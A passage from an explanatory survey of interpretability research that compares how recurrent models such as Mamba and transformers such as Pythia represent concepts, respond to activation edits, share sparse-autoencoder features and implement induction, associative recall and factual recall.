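The Space Needle prompt shows one way the recurrent state and the residual stream can differ. At layer 28, the state lens ranks Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle drops out of the top 100 at every layer during "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token. Other prompts don't all follow this pattern. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appears late in the residual stream and never reaches the state lens's top 100, yet the model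 answers correctly.

Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five at any layer. Near the end of the list, the count was 6.7 for Mamba-2's state and 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer. These figures don't show that Mamba-2 remembers more, because Pythia can look up earlier words in its KV cache, which the lens did not read.

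### Naming a concept and reasoning from it

A readable concept may still have no influence on the output, so Wang and Reid tried replacing one concept with another. If a and b are unit vectors for the old and new concepts, taken from the lens, their edit changes an activation x to

x′ = x + |x·a| (b − a)

Taking the absolute value of x·a keeps the edit pointing from the old concept towards the new one even when x·a is negative. The edit was applied throughout the prompt, in the middle half of the layers.

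The first test was whether an edit could make the model name a new concept. For example, a model might answer "Canada" when asked to name a country, and the edit was meant to change the answer to "Brazil". Editing both the residual stream and the state put the new word in Mamba-2's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. Editing the state alone did so in 258, and random changes of the same size to the state never did.

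Getting the model to reason from the new concept was much harder. If a prompt asks for Einstein's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the model should answer "Isaac". Mamba-2 instead answered "Newton", as did the other recurrent models tested. In 90 trials, the same joint edit produced the requested answer only 6 times, and the model gave that answer in one trial even without an edit. In 37 trials, the model output the new concept itself.

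The different scoring rules don't explain the gap, because the new word was Mamba-2's top prediction in 314 of the 335 naming trials. Mamba-2's limited ability explains some of the gap, because it answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly. But even on those 25, the edit produced the requested answer only 4 times. One possible reason is that the lens finds directions that make the model say a word, so adding one may promote the word without changing the facts the model retrieves.

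Pythia showed the same gap, with 298 successes in 399 naming trials and 2 in 90 reasoning trials, so recurrence does not seem to be the cause. Wang and Reid cite their earlier work on Qwen3.6 27B, a larger transformer, which gave the requested answer in 47 of 90 trials under a different edit. Model size or the type of edit may therefore matter a great deal.

In Mamba-3 1.5B, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing both the state and the residual stream produced it in none. In one prompt, where the edit replaced "elephant" with "snake", editing only the state gave the requested answer, "tongue", while editing both gave "snake". In the 2024 study, by contrast, combining the two kinds of steering usually helped a little.

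Wang and Reid caution that their models differ in training data, size, tokeniser and ability, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of architecture. They scored only concepts that fit in a single token, and they did not match the sizes of different types of edit. They also saved only the first predicted tokens on the reasoning task, which limits what they can say about why the edits failed. The purely recurrent models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

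In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the updates that recurrent layers write to their states. Replacing an update with a learned feature disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the update did at 92.4% of tested positions in Gated DeltaNet (another recurrent design) and 88.1% in Mamba-2. A related edit to the state steered text generation in Gated DeltaNet but failed in Mamba-2. Paulo and colleagues had already steered a recurrent layer's memory in 2024, although Young believes the *WriteSAE* result is the first reported.

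## Whether transformers and RNNs learn the same features and circuits

Paulo and colleagues fitted their lenses, probes and steering vectors afresh to each model, so their results leave open whether the models share features. Refitting can hide differences between models. Suppose two models held the same information in different coordinates, so that wherever one had the activation h, the other had Mh for some invertible matrix M. A probe that scores activations in the first model as w·h has an exact counterpart in the second:

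((M⁻¹)ᵀ w) · (Mh) = w·h

A probe trained on the second model could find this counterpart and do just as well. This is harmless, since the features are the same and only the coordinates differ. But retraining the probe for each model can also hide real differences between them. A probe for true answers adds up evidence from the whole activation vector, so it might rely on a single general truth feature in one model and on a dozen narrow features for geography, arithmetic and so on in another, and still reach an AUROC of 0.8 in both.

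### Matching features between models

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features separately from two small models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, then looked for matches between the two sets of features. The models share a tokeniser and were trained on the same dataset, the Pile. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24.

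They trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models. Each SAE computes

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

x̂ = Σ f_i(x) d_i, with the sum running over i = 1, …, 24,576.

Here x is an activation vector with 768 coordinates, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is how strongly that feature fires. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x and penalises total firing, so only a few features fire on each token.

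Directions in the two residual streams have no common coordinates, so Wang and colleagues compared when features fire rather than where they point. They ran both models on the same million tokens of web text and recorded every feature's activations. They then gave each Pythia feature i the score

ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, v_j),

where v_i is the list of its activations and j runs over Mamba's features. A score of 1 means that some Mamba feature rises and falls in exact proportion to the Pythia feature.

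The average score was 0.74. Features can fail to match for reasons unrelated to architecture, so Wang and colleagues ran two reference comparisons. Matching Pythia against another Pythia trained from a different random seed gave 0.76, and matching two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia gave 0.81.

A feature's correlation with itself is 1. Retraining the SAEs alone lowers the average correlation to 0.81, retraining the transformer too lowers it to 0.76, and replacing the transformer with Mamba lowers it to 0.74. That last score suggests that the architectures hardly differ when it is compared with the 0.76 for a retrained transformer, though it would suggest quite a large difference if compared with a perfect score.

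The gap of 0.02 is probably slightly too small. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba and 295,000 in the second Pythia, and the best of more candidates tends to score higher. The gap also varied across features. For 90% of Pythia's features, the score against Mamba minus the score against the second Pythia was between −0.22 and 0.14, so a minority had a clearly worse match in Mamba.

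Two further results support the idea that the models are similar. Matching features tend to sit at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 usually has its best match around Mamba's layer 10. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 169-million-parameter RWKV, they got nearly the same results, with slightly lower scores.

The best matches were mostly simple features that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from the examples that activated it most. More complex features tended to have lower correlations, mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features might respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples, which would lower their correlation. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning.

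A match between single-token features is weak evidence for universality. Both models use the same tokens and add each token's embedding directly to the residual stream, so a feature for "(" takes very little learning. Using a second Pythia as a baseline for Mamba partly corrects for this, because simple features raise both averages. But the features that matter most for safety, such as one that tracks whether a statement is true, are likely to be complex, and complex features match less closely.

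A Pythia feature without a match in Mamba's SAEs may still exist in Mamba, because SAEs can miss features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs can learn different sets of features even when only their random starting weights differ. This is compatible with an average of 0.81, because many features can match almost perfectly while others have no close partner, and several features can share the same best match. Wang and colleagues also note that SAEs capture only some of a model's features and may merge several into one.

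Later comparisons put the share of features that match across architectures as low as 5% and as high as 99.98%, but neither figure is good evidence. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with features of a smaller Pythia. They scored each pair by the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does, and counted scores above 0.35 as aligned. But the best matches scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and they set the threshold after seeing this range. They also had no null distribution to show how unrelated features would score. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance. Sunku Mohan and colleagues report that 5% of features transfer between Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small. Their GPT-2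 was trained on Wikitext-2 and their Mamba on the much larger Pile, so the training data could explain the low figure. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) provide more informative results in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, where they compare Mamba-1.4B with four transformers on 160 short texts. For each text, they checked whether the final layers of two models had the same nearest neighbor among the other texts. Pairs of transformers agreed 39% of the time on average and pairs that included Mamba agreed 23% of the time, while chance agreement was 0.6%. But when they fitted a linear map from each model to every other model, Mamba's pairs were no longer the weakest, so part of the gap may come from the models using different coordinates.

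### Number features

Another approach is to compare how different models represent one kind of information. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for numbers in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained a transformer, an LSTM and two newer RNNs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. Each model had about 300 million parameters. They then examined the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token.

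A Fourier transform of these embeddings shows whether any part of them repeats at regular intervals. A spike at period 10, for example, means something in the embedding repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does. All four models had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. So did older word embeddings such as word2vec, and even counts of how often each number appears in the training text.

Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict a number's last digit from its embedding. The table gives the probes' accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training.

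| Model | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | near 0 |

Word2vec scored 29.3. The transformer and the two newer RNNs all did well. Changing the transformer's optimiser changed its score by more than the gap between the transformer and either RNN.

The LSTM had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, yet its probe did no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues show how this can happen with a simple construction. Write each number as n = r + 10m, so that 437 has r = 7 and m = 43, and let its embedding be

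e(n) = A r + B m.

The size of the spike depends only on A. If B is tiny, the numbers ending in 7 lie close together, and a linear probe can separate the ten groups. If A is 1 and B is 10, then e(n) = n and the embedding is the number line. The numbers ending in 7 are now spread out among the others, so a linear probe is close to useless, although the spike is the same size as before. In the LSTM, variation among numbers with the same last digit similarly drowned out the periodic pattern.

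When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies, the transformer still developed the spikes, but its probe accuracy fell to chance. The frequencies of numbers in the training text are therefore enough to produce the spikes, and models can share a feature by one measure just because of those frequencies. This is a reason to be careful with claims of universality that rely on a single measure of similarity.

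Modern RNNs still resemble transformers by the stricter measure. Recurrence can't explain why the LSTM is different, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too. Adding residual connections to the LSTM helped it learn the linearly readable form. The residual stream may therefore affect which representations a model learns, as well as giving the lenses and probes a common place to read from. The evidence is narrow, though, because these comparisons cover only number embeddings.

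### Induction in Mamba

The best-studied test case for circuits is induction, which means predicting [B] after the pattern [A][B]…[A]. For example, a model might predict "Potter" after "Harry Potter cast a spell on Harry". In a transformer, one attention head copies information about the first "Harry" to the position of "Potter". At the second "Harry", another head attends to "Potter" because it followed "Harry" earlier, and copies it into the prediction.

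Wang and colleagues looked for the equivalent in Mamba-130M using path patching. They ran the model on a normal sequence and on a corrupted one, in which they had replaced A or B with another token. They then copied a single activation from the corrupted run into the normal one, let the change spread only along certain paths, and measured how far the score (logit) for B fell. Working backwards from the output, they found the following:

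1. The recurrent state in layer 17 matters most. Patching it just before the second A lowered the score by 8 to 10.
2. The key information enters this state at the token after B. Patching the state's input there lowered the score by 9 to 17, while patching it at the other positions they tested had almost no effect.
3. That input comes from Mamba's short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it. Patching what the convolution receives from A or from B lowered the score by 8 to 15.

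In the example, the convolution in layer 17 brings "Harry" and "Potter" together at the word "cast", and the layer writes the pair into its state. The state carries the pair forward until "Harry" appears again.

Layer 17 may not be the only layer involved. Patching layer 20 also had an effect, though a smaller one. When the two As were 64 or 128 tokens apart, patching layer 12 lowered the score by about 2, more than patching layer 20 did.

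Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm. Both attach a token to the one before it, store the pair, and use the first token to retrieve the second. Apart from the components involved, the main difference is that Mamba forms the pair one token later. Its convolution could combine the two tokens at the position of the second, and they don't know why it doesn't. They saw the same delay in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object.

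They acknowledge that the comparison is qualitative. Their experiments also show more about how the model stores the pair in its state than about how, at the second A, it retrieves the pair from among everything else stored there.

### Associative recall

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (2025) seems at first to contradict this. Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on associative recall, in which a sequence lists key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model must give that key's value. For example, the answer after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3.

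To locate the mechanism, Arora and colleagues corrupted the relevant key so that the model could no longer answer, then restored the original activation at one position between the first and second layers. If restoring it at the value (the 3) brings the answer back, the first layer must already have attached the key to the value, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If only restoring it at the final C brings the answer back, the first layer has both associated the key with the value and retrieved the value, which they call direct retrieval.

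In the largest transformer, restoring the value position raised the probability of the right answer to 100%. In the largest Mamba, restoring that position raised it to only 5%, while restoring the final position raised it to 90%, as high as it was without corruption. DeltaNet, another recurrent model, behaved like Mamba. But Based, which combines short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less computation, behaved like the transformer, so the difference is not simply between transformers and all other models.

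This test covers only what passes between layers, so it can't distinguish the steps inside a layer. When Arora and colleagues intervened on the output of Mamba's convolution, they found that the convolution was moving information about the key after all. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, the information went to the next key, the token immediately after the value. In the example, information about the first C ends up at F.

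Wang and colleagues had found the same position, one token after B, in a Mamba trained on ordinary text. In both studies, Mamba forms the association with its convolution and stores it in the state of the same layer. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction, so the two studies largely agree. Both find that Mamba associates two tokens and later retrieves one from the other, using different parts and a different position from a transformer. Whether this counts as the same mechanism as a transformer's depends on how abstractly one describes it.

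The disagreement shows a risk in using circuit-based tools on new architectures. A test designed for a two-layer transformer circuit missed a similar process within a single layer of Mamba. Probes and lenses avoid this problem because they do not require a computation to have a particular layout.

Mamba's architecture does not fully determine which mechanism it learns. Without the short convolution, Mamba could not learn associative recall. Arora and colleagues then designed a harder task in which a key and its value need not be next to each other. Mamba learned this task without the convolution, reaching 93% in the largest model. It used two layers and stored the key at the value's position, much as a transformer does. Mamba can learn something close to the transformer's circuit, then, and perhaps it usually doesn't because the convolution allows a simpler solution. These were small models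 trained on artificial tasks, so larger models trained on text might behave differently.

### Factual recall

Evidence from larger models also shows that the two architectures use a similar process but divide it differently among their components. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) found that when Mamba-2.8b and the transformer Pythia-2.8b complete a statement such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", the early and middle layers matter most at the last token of the name, and later layers matter most at the end of the prompt. A technique for rewriting single facts in transformers also worked on Mamba, but Mamba had no component that, like Pythia's MLPs, acted mainly at the name.
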